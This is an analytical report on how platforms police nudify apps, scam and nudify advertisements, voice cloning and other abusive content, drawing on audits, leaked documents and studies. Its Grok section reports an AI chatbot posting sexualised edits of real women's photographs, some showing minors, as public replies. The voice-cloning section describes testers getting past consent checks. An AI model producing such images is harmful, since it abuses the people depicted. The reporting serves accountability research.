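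Meta gave its resellers' advertisements special protection from automatic removal. If software flagged one, it stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had placed $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in a month, mostly under this protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the resellers responsible, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing accounts responsible for a tenth of the spending, but first wanted to check that the colleagues in charge of advertising growth had no objection.

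### Meta's reply

Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and he denied that Meta acts only when forced to. He also said that the China team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

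The limit on enforcement losses matters more to the argument than the disputed 10%. Even if the true figure were 3%, or about $5 billion, it would be five times the largest fine Meta expected. Stone's explanation of the limit is hard to reconcile with what the manager who oversaw the work told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails", but the manager may have treated a projection as stricter than it was.

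Meta also says that user reports of scam advertisements fell by 58% over 18 months and that it removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Stone also said the company had doubled its target for reducing scams. These would be substantial improvements, but user reports are a poor measure of nudify advertising, because men who want the app have no reason to report the advertisement and the women whose photographs they use never see it.

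Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive who worked on advertising integrity there until 2020, told Lazarus that a platform can measure how often each agency's advertisements break the rules and drop the worst agencies. He also thinks tolerating scams is bad business in the long run, because people who stop trusting advertisements respond less to all of them.

### From scams to nudify advertisements

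The documents may understate the problem for nudify apps, partly because of Leathern's argument about trust. Scams cost Facebook's own users money, but nudify apps mostly harm other people, so their advertisements damage users' trust less. If the reputational damage from scams was too small to justify action, the damage from nudify apps is likely to be even smaller, except when journalists publish examples.

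On the other hand, Meta has very little revenue from nudify advertisements to protect. It could ban every such advertiser without coming near the $135 million revenue limit, so the limit can't explain why it failed to block domains that Indicator had already supplied. The failure looks more like a lack of attention. Meta classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem in 2022, and it may likewise have given little engineering time to nudify advertisements, which bring in perhaps a few million dollars.

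The inference is strongest for advertisements that came through resellers. The 19% estimate for China explicitly included pornography, and the May 2025 sample included sexual content. GatherOne appears in both bodies of evidence. A Reuters reporter who openly said he wanted to run banned advertisements got an account through an agency that worked with GatherOne, and his advertisement promising a 10% weekly return ran without trouble. Nudify advertisers who bought through the same channel probably benefited from the same delays in enforcement. Many others opened accounts under invented names, and the relevant evidence for them is the document in which Meta estimated the cost of verification and decided against it.

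### Grok on X

X owned both the model and the platform where people saw its pictures. In late December 2025, users found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask the chatbot Grok to show her in a bikini or less clothing. Grok posted the result as a public reply, where her friends and colleagues might see it. 9to5Mac's *Report claims App Store hosts widespread nonconsensual AI undressing apps* notes that some of the pictures were of minors.

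Estimates of the scale vary because researchers counted different things. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, examined what Grok's account posted on X over 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 images an hour, or roughly 160,000 a day, that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. From this it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images (270,000 a day), including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition included realistic pictures of people in swimwear, and it did not look at users' requests. The total therefore includes images of invented people, and perhaps of users who wanted a picture of themselves, so it is not an estimate of NCII. Neither this method nor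 Oh's can identify which pictures showed a real woman who had not agreed to them. Even if only one in ten of Oh's images did, Grok was producing about 16,000 such images a day.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, though the separate Grok app still offered it free. The change probably reduced abuse, since most users don't pay and a payment card makes an abuser easier to identify. But subscribers could still generate abusive images, so the remaining abusers on the platform were paying customers. Meta's practice of charging suspected fraudsters more in ad auctions has the same weakness.

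Five days later, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. The company ran the model, so it could have filtered requests from the start. Pressure grew during those weeks as regulators in several countries opened inquiries or threatened to act. The decision rule predicts this pattern, although a company surprised by how people used a new feature might also have needed two weeks to respond.

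Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but neither company did. Both stores still offered Grok when the Tech Transparency Project published its January audit, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. Apple did privately threaten to remove Grok, AppleInsider reports. Apple later told the senators that it had found both apps in breach of its rules and had demanded better moderation. It judged that X had largely fixed its problems, rejected an update to Grok as inadequate, and approved a later version.

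Apple said it kept the apps because the developers had complied. This is a respectable reason, and the threat to remove the apps may have achieved more than removing them would have, because people could still have used X and Grok in a web browser. Google's reasons are harder to judge.

Size probably mattered too. Apple removed at least 28 nudify-capable apps that January, all with far smaller audiences than X's, but it negotiated with xAI. AppleInsider points out that Apple's rules allow pornography in an app if it is not the app's sole purpose, which favours large general platforms over small specialised ones. Removing X would have angered millions of people who had never used Grok to undress anyone, and cost Apple its commission on subscriptions bought through the store. After 9 January, some of those subscriptions also paid for access to Grok's image generator.

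## Voice cloning: tests of consent checks and rules for tools

Cloning a voice takes only seconds of audio. Speechify, which sells software that reads text aloud, accepts clips of 5 to 60 seconds for cloning, according to *Draft Complaint* (2026), in which the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America asks regulators to investigate the company. The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026) cites a campaign group's figure of about three seconds for a convincing copy. A voicemail greeting is long enough, so a stranger could use one to clone a person's voice.

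Voice cloning can harm people who are deceived by the copy. A letter from Senator Hassan, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), describes three New Hampshire families who lost around $20,000 to callers claiming that a relative needed bail. One victim recalled "my son's voice full of terror". Cloning can also harm the person copied. A performer may lose work to a copy, and in January 2024 someone used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote.

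Losses to voice-cloning scams are hard to estimate. The FBI put losses to AI-related scams at $893 million in 2025, according to ThreatCluster's *Congressional Action Against AI Voice Cloning Fraud*, but that includes other uses of AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites $3.5 billion in reported losses to impersonation scams that year, most of which may have involved no AI. NBC Miami notes that there is little research on how often scammers use AI voices, and that fake calls from relatives in trouble are older than the technology. Victims who thought they heard a relative may have heard either a cloned voice or a human impersonator.

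### Consumer Reports' test

The best-known test of voice-cloning products is *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which the American consumer group Consumer Reports published in March 2025. It covered Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. These companies run the cloning tools they sell, so they resemble X with Grok more than a hub that stores other people's files.

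The researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing recordings with each of the six products, to see whether any had a technical mechanism to confirm that the speaker had agreed. Four had none. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required the user to tick a box or make a similar declaration. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the researchers easily got past that. Descript required the speaker to record a specific consent statement, which was harder, though still possible, to fake.

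Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript also required only a name and an email address to open an account, according to Claburn. This leaves the companies with little information to help the police find a customer who misuses their tools.

Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists the test's limits, including its small sample, its reliance on information from the companies themselves, and some companies' failure to reply. These limits affect the main finding much less than they affect claims about companies' internal practices, because the researchers could see directly whether ticking a box was enough.

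Expense is unlikely to explain why four products lacked a consent check, since Descript offered clones free and Resemble AI charged $1, and both had some kind of check. A better explanation is the revenue a company would lose by adding a check. A tick box is convenient both for an audiobook publisher whose narrator has agreed but is abroad and for a customer who has no permission.

Suppose a live check costs 10 cents per clone and drives away 5% of lawful customers, each of whom pays $6 and gets $20 of value from the product. (All figures are invented.) The company loses 40 cents per clone, 10 cents to run the check and 30 cents in lost sales. Society loses $1.10 per clone, the same 10 cents plus $1 of value that lawful customers no longer get. If one clone in a thousand leads to a $5,000 fraud, the average harm is $5 per clone, so the check is worthwhile for society if it prevents more than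 22% of that harm. The company still has no financial reason to adopt the check unless somebody can make the company pay for the fraud.

### Tests before and since

The news outlet Proof examined eight voice-cloning platforms in 2024. Hassan's letter quotes Proof's conclusion that most companies made "little or no attempt" to ensure that the people whose voices were cloned had consented.

The Consumer Federation of America, working with law students at UCLA, tested Speechify again for its July 2026 complaint. By then Speechify asked the speaker to read a script, but the testers could still clone other people. They cloned a private person and a public figure, and had the cloned voices read messages from well-known scams. They also had a clone of Biden repeat the 2024 message to New Hampshire voters. The complaint is advocacy and covers only one company, but anyone with an account could check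 most of its findings.

Speechify had also begun to charge for cloning. The cheapest plan that includes it costs $19 a month, and the complaint alleges that customers must pay for a full year ($228) without refunds. This price is very unlikely to drive out abusers, as a price can in Hua and Spier's model. The New Hampshire families lost an average of almost $7,000 each, so the price would deter many hobbyists before it deterred a competent fraudster.

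ElevenLabs describes much stronger safeguards than the tick box that Consumer Reports found. According to its *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), the company compares an uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. It screens samples against a list of "No Go Voices", such as politicians and celebrities, and checks the text that users want read aloud for scams. It can also trace audio to the account that made it. It has offered a free detector since 2023, and Sood (2026), in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*, dates the company's inaudible watermark to June 2026.

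ElevenLabs does not specify there which clones must pass the live check. Its technical documentation page *Get PVC verification captcha* describes the check for "professional" clones, which customers can make only of their own voices. Professional clones require a $22-a-month plan, while "instant" clones start at $6, according to the software company Fora Soft. A scammer would probably choose an instant clone, so the check's value depends a good deal on whether it applies to instant clones.

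The list of blocked voices does not protect private people. A company worried about its reputation would protect politicians first, because faking a president's voice makes national news, unlike faking the voice of someone's grandson. Politicians are also easier to protect with a list, because ElevenLabs can easily get a sample of a senator's voice to compare with uploads but has no sample of most other people's voices. A live check needs no list, so it is far more useful to private people.

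In April 2026, Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone a blocked voice it had detected, how many it had stopped in time and how many had succeeded. She sent similar letters to Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED. Their answers would be much better evidence than a list of safeguards.

### Hosted voices and copyright complaints

App stores and model hubs also distribute voice-cloning technology. Speechify's reading app, which began as an aid for people with dyslexia, is in both Apple's and Google's stores. Apple gave it a design award for inclusivity in 2025, about three months after Consumer Reports published its test. Neither store could sensibly treat such a company like the maker of a nudify app. Hugging Face hosts general open-weight models that can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, as well as models of particular singers' voices, which are the closest equivalent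 to celebrity adapters.

Record companies have gotten some imitations removed. In April 2023, after Universal Music Group objected, streaming services took down a song that falsely seemed to be by Drake and the Weeknd, within days of it becoming popular. Later that year, the chat platform Discord closed a large server whose members exchanged voice models of singers, following copyright complaints. Hugging Face also cited a rights holder's request when it removed the model that made Xi Jinping appear to sing.

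The widow of Phil Sayer, the late actor who recorded "Mind the gap" announcements for the London Underground, found a clone of his voice on a consumer cloning platform, and the family had to campaign for its removal. *The Deepfake Watchlist* (Ahmed, 2026) relays this account from a report by the broadcaster LBC. Ahmed runs Resemble AI and so has a commercial interest in how people see other cloning platforms.

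These few cases suggest that copyright owners get faster action than private victims, at least in the United States. The cases are not a fair sample, because a famous song attracts more attention than most complaints. But hosts have a good legal reason to favour copyright owners, because Section 230 does not shield them from copyright claims and damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 per work. Record companies also employ people to send copyright notices. A private person who reports that a cloned voice is hers relies on rights that vary by state, and the host may risk nothing by ignoring her.

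Even record companies have an uncertain legal claim when they object only to the use of a voice. American copyright protects a recording, but anyone may make a new recording that imitates it, however closely. Universal could send YouTube a copyright notice about the fake Drake song because it included a snippet of an existing recording. A voice model may contain no such snippet, even if somebody trained it on a singer's albums.

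### The ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act

Tennessee, whose music industry wanted stronger protection, passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act in 2024. It took effect that July. The Act protects a person's voice, including a simulation of it, against unauthorised commercial use. It also lets people sue anyone who makes available a tool, service or algorithm whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's likeness or voice without authorisation. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on an artist's behalf.

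California's AB 621 uses a similar test for deepfake pornography services, and the test has a similar weakness here. A general cloning product probably falls outside it, because most customers copy their own voices or have permission. The Consumer Federation of America nevertheless accuses Speechify of violating the Act. A court would have to decide whether unauthorised copying is the main function of a product that makes no real attempt to check consent. That seems difficult to prove when the same product also reads textbooks to dyslexic students.

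A downloadable model of one singer's voice fits the test much better. It has one function, and if the singer never agreed, that function is unauthorised. So the ELVIS Act may apply most clearly to the individual files on model hubs. The EU's nudification ban may not cover those files. A hub would still argue that Section 230 protects it, since the ELVIS Act is a state law.

The NO FAKES Act would avoid that argument by creating a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (Roll Call, 2026).

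The version introduced in 2025 treated tools separately from the copies people make with them. It covered any product or service that was primarily designed to copy specifically identified people without permission, had little other commercial use, or was marketed by its maker for that purpose. A general cloning service would usually fall outside all three categories, but a hub would have more reason to remove a model named after a singer.

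The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, although a few senators had free-speech concerns that they hoped to resolve before a full vote (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt by its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, to pass it on the Senate floor (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). The Senate could still hold an ordinary vote, but the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

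Both laws give rights to the person whose voice is cloned, so they do little for a grandmother who sends money to a scammer using a clone of her grandson's voice.

The British campaign Save Our Voices Now also wants people to own their voices as intellectual property, but it would make AI developers prove consent, and a ticked box would be poor proof. It wants British courts to enforce this ownership right against any platform with users in the UK. More than 80 performers supported the campaign in August 2026.

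### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The FTC came closer to protecting the people scammers deceive. In February 2024, it finalized a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, and proposed extending it to cover individuals. The proposal would also have made it illegal to supply goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that someone will use them for unlawful impersonation.

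It is unclear what a cloning company would need to know to break the rule. Every cloning company knows, as a telephone company does, that some customers will commit fraud, but very few know which ones. The rule would come close to requiring consent checks if this general knowledge were enough, but it would change little if the FTC had to show that a company knew about a particular customer.

The FTC had not adopted the proposal by August 2025, when Consumer Reports delivered a petition with more than 75,000 signatures. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* asks the agency to "recommence" the work, which implies that the work had stopped. Biometric Update's *Voice cloning tools give rise to cacophony of impersonation fraud* also covers the petition.

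Consumer Reports thinks voice-cloning products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. However, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless the company has also broken a specific rule or order. A final rule would expose cloning companies to penalties of about $53,000 per violation.

### Differences from nudify apps

Unlike apps sold for digitally undressing people, voice cloning has many lawful users, including translators, film editors and people who are losing the ability to speak. A consent check is a better remedy than removing the tools, and it is fairly easy to add because the speaker can give consent in the same recording the software needs. But a strict live check would exclude people who have lost their voice and have only old recordings. A company could review those requests by hand.

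Victims of voice cloning also have more trouble finding out which tool made the copy. A schoolgirl may learn from classmates which app made a fake picture of her, but someone who gets a call from a cloned voice doesn't see the app and probably has no recording, so neither ElevenLabs' detector nor its watermark would help. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel in 2023 that he nearly wired money after a tearful call from his "son" and stopped only because his real son called him (Axios, *AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025).

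The Biden call was an exception, because thousands of people received it and some kept the recording. The security company Pindrop concluded that the caller had probably used ElevenLabs' technology, and ElevenLabs suspended an account. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and the telephone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million, but ElevenLabs paid nothing. If a cloning company faces no penalty in such a well-documented case, it is unlikely to face one over a private call that nobody recorded.

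The evidence on voice cloning is also thinner than the evidence on images. The three tests cover at most 15 products, while the image studies cover hundreds of apps and tens of thousands of models. The tests examine companies that run their own tools, so they reveal little about how Apple, Google or Hugging Face police voice clones made with other people's software. They show what a product allows but not how often customers abuse it. The monitored image demo on Hugging Face recorded what visitors asked for, which is much more informative.

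As with images, users can avoid the commercial services' checks by running open-source software themselves, as Consumer Reports' researcher acknowledged to The Register. A fraud ring that makes hundreds of calls is more likely to do this than a teenager who wants to fake a recording of a teacher saying something obscene.

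## Before and after: what happened when a host's costs changed

Counts and tests capture a host's conduct at one moment. Comparing what hosts did before and after their costs suddenly changed can help show whether they police more when misuse costs them more. Each such change is a natural experiment, meaning an event outside researchers' control that allows this kind of comparison. These experiments are rough because other things usually changed at the same time.

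### Payment processors and Civitai

In spring 2025, Civitai's card payment processors put pressure on the site. On 23 April, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes. It also stopped people earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. This did not satisfy the card processor. On 19 May, Civitai announced that card payments would stop on 23 May, after which users could no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. On 22 May, it banned all models and images of real people.

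The ban came three days after the payments announcement. By contrast, Civitai had barely enforced its 2024 ban on bounties for content depicting real people, which it adopted when no processor had publicly threatened to leave.

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also blamed the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that same Monday. These laws may have influenced the decision, but they don't explain its timing well. The Take It Down Act gave platforms a year to prepare and does not cover models. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and adds that it had to be finished that week. The effect of press coverage is harder to separate from that of payment pressure, because 404 Media had reported on Civitai repeatedly and may have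 brought the site to the processors' attention.

A payment processor can put much more pressure on a small host than most courts can, because it can cut off most of the site's income within days without having to prove that anyone broke a law. By comparison, the models of real people had directly brought in very little money.

The ban covered every depiction of a real person, however innocent. It included fan art of a film character who looked like the actor, such as Civitai's example of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Two of the deleted models copied Vladimir Putin's likeness, and 404 Media suggests that people might want those for mockery or criticism. Civitai could in principle have kept models whose subjects had consented, but it had no system for checking consent and only a few days to act. It said it was working with other companies on consent standards that might allow some models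 to return.

### Where the models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a list of the deleted models, and a reporter used it to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Users had begun to organise the copying of models on the chat platform Discord in early May, before the ban, when Civitai first warned of changes. Civitai then gave the original uploaders a short period to retrieve their files.

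One in ten is a minimum count of files, and it doesn't measure misuse. If users copied the most popular models first, a tenth of the files could account for far more than a tenth of the pictures. Wagner and Cetinic also point out that earlier downloads remain on people's own computers and may circulate privately. But the copies on Hugging Face were harder to use than the originals. They had generic names, so a search for an actress would not find them, whereas Civitai had displayed sample pictures and offered image generation on the same site. Nobody knows how many abusive pictures people made before and after the ban, which would be the best measure of its effect.

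Hugging Face had no similar threat to its payments, and it left some of the copies up for months. 404 Media notes that Hugging Face's content policy did not expressly forbid copying a real person's likeness, which may explain some of the delay. Difficulty finding the files does not explain it, because the researchers' list included each file's digital fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from its contents. Hugging Face could have calculated the same fingerprints for its own files and found every unaltered copy, whatever its name.

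Many Civitai creators moved to another hub, Tensor.Art. In July 2025, Tensor.Art, like Civitai before it, restricted depictions of real celebrities because of pressure from payment processors. Hugging Face did not face the same pressure, possibly because it earns most of its money from developers and companies that have nothing to do with models that depict celebrities.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on Civitai's milder April rules. Of the models they counted that first appeared in April 2025, 62% were on the archive that lists copies from other sites. The archive added 79% of those on 24 April, the day after Civitai announced the rules. Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the rules may have influenced where developers chose to publish. But because the archive consists of copies, the jump looks more like bulk copying than thousands of developers deciding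 to leave.

New uploads to Civitai barely changed, from 451 models of the kinds they counted in April to 446 in May. The milder rules evidently did little to discourage uploaders. These figures are much weaker evidence about the ban on depicting real people, which began only on 22 May and affected a small category in the count. A year later, the archive still gave access to 997 models that had been removed from Civitai, 12% of those that Wang and colleagues found there.

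### Removals after audits and letters

Apple and Google's situation changed when journalists, researchers and a city attorney repeatedly sent them the names of particular apps. Neither company faced a threat as serious as Civitai's in 2026.

| Prompt in 2026 | Apple removed | Google removed |
|---|---|---|
| January audit | 28 of 47 | 31 of 55 |
| April audit | 15 of 18 | 7 of 20 |
| San Francisco's letters in July | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 |

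Google and Apple both acted quickly. In January, Google told the broadcaster CNBC that it had suspended several apps, and hours later 31 were gone from its store, according to the Tech Transparency Project. The project counted 27 removals by Apple, which had announced 28. Apple also warned other developers to fix their apps. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that the April removals came after both companies were contacted about that audit.

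San Francisco threatened legal penalties in its letters, yet Apple removed a smaller share of the named apps than it had after either audit. It told four of the other developers to correct violations or face removal, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. It also began to close the accounts of the developers whose apps it had removed, a stronger penalty because it stops them from submitting another app under the same name. Google removed every app on the list. A comparison based on only 13 apps cannot show much, but the legal threat did not produce an obviously stronger response than questions from the press. The decision rule predicts this result if the fines are too small to matter and hosts act mainly to avoid bad publicity.

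Removing apps had limited effects. IBTimes UK reports that by April, new apps had replaced those removed in January. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found that apps still worked on the group's test phones after the stores had taken them down, so a removal stops new customers from finding an app but may not stop existing customers from making pictures with it.

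### Apple's new rules

Apple revised its developer guidelines on 16 October 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). The Tech Transparency Project had contacted the company about its third audit three days earlier.

One revised App Store rule explicitly requires apps to moderate non-consensual intimate imagery, whether or not AI made it. Developers must actively prevent and remove such images or lose their place in the store. A new rule prohibits apps from hiding their real purpose during review, and developers who break it can also lose their membership of Apple's developer programme (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*).

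Apple had probably been working on the revision already, since three days is very little time to draft rules for developers worldwide and the revision also covered subjects besides nudify apps. San Francisco's letters and the approaching EU ban on nudification systems are equally plausible causes, and the enquiry may have affected only when Apple announced the revision.

It is also unclear how much the rules changed. Apple said that its guidelines had long prohibited nudify apps and hidden features. In *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, Tsai (2026) criticizes Apple for responding to a failure to enforce its rules by strengthening rules that already covered the problem, and argues that app review cannot defend against apps that change after they are reviewed. This criticism of the rule on hidden features is fair, but the duty to prevent abusive images may matter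 more, because it moves some of the work to developers, who can filter requests that Apple never sees.

The first test of the new rule came 17 days later, when WIRED published its investigation of the disguised apps. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens in a week. Seventeen days is too short to judge the rule, but Apple had not found those apps on its own in the year before it either.

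### Lasting policing or removal of named apps

Much of the evidence fits the view that Apple and Google removed only the apps that others named and left up those that nobody reported. In an earlier case, Apple did not remove three apps that advertised non-consensual nude images until 404 Media sent it links to them. The outlet took this as a sign that Apple could not find the apps itself. The replacements that appeared by April 2026 suggest that little had changed.

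But there are signs of more general policing, especially at Google. Google told TechSpot (*San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*) that it had suspended hundreds of apps with nudification features, many more than the audits or San Francisco had named on Google Play by then. It had also acted against most of the disguised apps before WIRED contacted it. The two stores removed 31 apps from the October audit about two weeks before the researchers asked Apple for comment.

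Because the audits' methods changed, they cannot show whether the store finds these apps itself. A better test would repeat the same searches every month, report half of the apps found, keep the other half secret, and compare how many in each group stayed in the store. If both groups disappeared at the same rate, the store would be finding the apps itself.

### Meta's pledge and lawsuit

Well before Meta announced a crackdown on nudify advertisements, it had removed some that journalists reported. One service got 90% of the visits to three of its web addresses from Facebook and Instagram. When the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis reported those addresses, Meta removed their advertisements, but about 230 of the same advertisements stayed online for a fourth address, according to 404 Media. The service bought them through Facebook pages with invented owners, so closing one page did little to stop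 the advertisements.

In the same article, 404 Media describes a test by AI Forensics that helps to show whether Meta was unable or unwilling to act. Researchers uploaded nude pictures to Facebook and Instagram as ordinary users, and Meta promptly removed them, but it did not remove the same pictures when the researchers submitted them as advertisements. Meta could clearly recognise the pictures, so it either did not apply the same checks to paying customers or applied them with a much higher threshold.

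In June 2025, Meta promised stronger action and sued the Hong Kong developer behind the service, which had run more than 8,000 advertisements in two weeks. Suing one developer costs Meta much less than verifying all its advertisers, and the economic theory predicts that a lawsuit against a single hard-to-reach developer will barely affect supply.

The later counts only partly support this. They show that nudify advertising continued after the pledge, but they are not reliable enough to show whether the pledge reduced it. Indicator's totals average about 2,100 advertisements a month in 2025 and roughly 1,600 a month between February and September 2026, a fall of about a quarter. But the 2025 total includes months after the pledge, Indicator may have searched differently in the two periods, and AI Forensics found far more advertisements from a single network in 2026.

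Meta's response to the GatherOne report in July 2026 again targeted apps that others had identified. According to the Daily Herald's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, Report Says*, Meta banned one app after questions from Bloomberg and blocked links to several others. Reviewers of the banned app had complained of child sexual abuse material, and it also disappeared from Google Play. GatherOne acted more broadly by suspending new accounts for nudify and face-swap services, which covered advertisers nobody had yet named.

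### How teenagers find these tools

Removing apps and advertisements achieves less if users already know another way to reach the tools. In Chad Steel's survey of American teenagers, more than half admitted using a nudification tool, and more than a third said they had been victims of one. The Daily Herald reports that Steel doubts removals will achieve much because many teenagers know how to reach the tools through messaging apps or the tools' own websites. This is his expert judgement, as the survey figures do not show what teenagers would do if an app disappeared.

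An earlier survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn, *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), suggests the opposite. Of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, 2% admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else, and most of these had learned about the tools through app stores, search engines or social media. But 2% is only about 24 people, and some of the other respondents may have lied. Steel's much higher figure includes pictures that teenagers made of themselves, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

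Both findings can be true if young people first discover the tools on large platforms and later return directly to the tools. In that case, removing apps and advertisements would deter new users more than existing ones, and a study would have to follow teenagers for a year or more to measure the full benefit.

### Copyright notices

Lawmakers have changed hosts' liability for other kinds of material, and researchers have had longer to measure the results. Since 1998, American copyright law has offered hosts a safe harbour based on notice and takedown.

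Takedown notices seem to reduce piracy at least somewhat. *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016) compares book sales before and after a publisher paid a company to find pirated copies and have them taken down. Sales of protected e-books rose about 14% relative to other titles, while printed books, which are a less close substitute for a pirated file, gained little.

Research on closing whole sites is more divided. American authorities shut the file-sharing service Megaupload in January 2012. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compared countries where Megaupload had been popular with countries where it had not, and estimated that the closure raised studios' digital film revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) examined cinema revenue instead, and found no gain for most films, a loss for some,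 and a gain for the biggest releases. One possible reason is that pirated copies also generate word of mouth for smaller films.

Displacement explains much of the variation in these results. When German police closed the country's most popular pirate streaming site in 2011, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert tracked individual users' browsing. Their *Catch Me If You Can* (2018) reports that piracy fell briefly, then recovered as people moved to other sites, some of them new. The market was then split among more sites, which made later enforcement harder.

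British courts ordered internet providers to block one large piracy site in 2012, 19 more in 2013 and 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang, 2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had not. Blocking the single site did not increase use of legal services, because its users went to other pirate sites or got around the block. Blocking 53 sites reduced piracy overall and raised visits to legal subscription services by 7% to 12%. Acting against many hosts at once evidently made finding a replacement tiresome enough that some people gave up.

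Notice and takedown also catches lawful material. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a random sample from 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% of the requests targeted material that plainly was not the work in question, and more than a quarter were questionable for other reasons. Google can refuse a bad request, so these figures don't measure how often material was wrongly removed.

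In 2004, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a text by a nineteenth-century author, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers, and then complained about it in the name of an invented rights holder. Seven of the ten took it down, apparently because that was easier than reading it. The sample is small, but the test is persuasive because a glance at the text would have revealed its age.

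### The 2018 law on sex-trafficking advertisements

In 2018, Congress created an exception to Section 230 through the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The law exposed websites to criminal charges for intentionally promoting or facilitating prostitution, and made it easier for states and victims to take legal action against sites that knowingly assisted sex trafficking.

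Some hosts responded before the law took effect. Within days of the Senate's vote in March, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its entire American personals section, including ordinary dating advertisements. It said that any service can be misused and that it could not risk all its other services for this one. This clear case of over-removal fits the theory well, because Craigslist earned little from personal advertisements and could have lost a lot in court.

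The law's effect on trafficking is much harder to identify. Federal agents used older laws to seize Backpage, the dominant site for sexual advertisements, on 6 April 2018, five days before President Trump signed FOSTA. Any change that spring could therefore be due to the seizure rather than FOSTA. Online sex advertisements fell steeply at first, and one of the law's sponsors claimed a reduction of nearly 90%, but The Washington Post's fact-checkers found that summer that much of the lost volume had already returned on other sites.

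The US Government Accountability Office, in *Sex Trafficking: Online Platforms and Federal Prosecutions* (2021), found that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offence only once in almost three years. It also reported that the market had split up as advertising sites moved abroad and buyers and sellers turned to social media, dating and messaging services. Investigators found it harder to collect evidence from foreign companies than from Backpage. Displacement can therefore reduce the benefit of closing a site and make the remaining harm harder to police.

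Some people whom the law did not target were worse off. *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) surveyed 98 sex workers who worked online. About 72% reported more financial instability after the law and Backpage's closure, and 34% reported more violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers recruited by an advocacy group, and the survey had no comparison group, so these percentages do not measure how much harm the law caused. But the responses describe harms that a count of deleted advertisements would miss. None of this evidence measures trafficking, which is largely hidden.

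### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, took full effect in January 2018. It required large social platforms to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. Platforms could be fined up to €50 million, enough to matter to a big company, for systematic failures but not for a single mistake.

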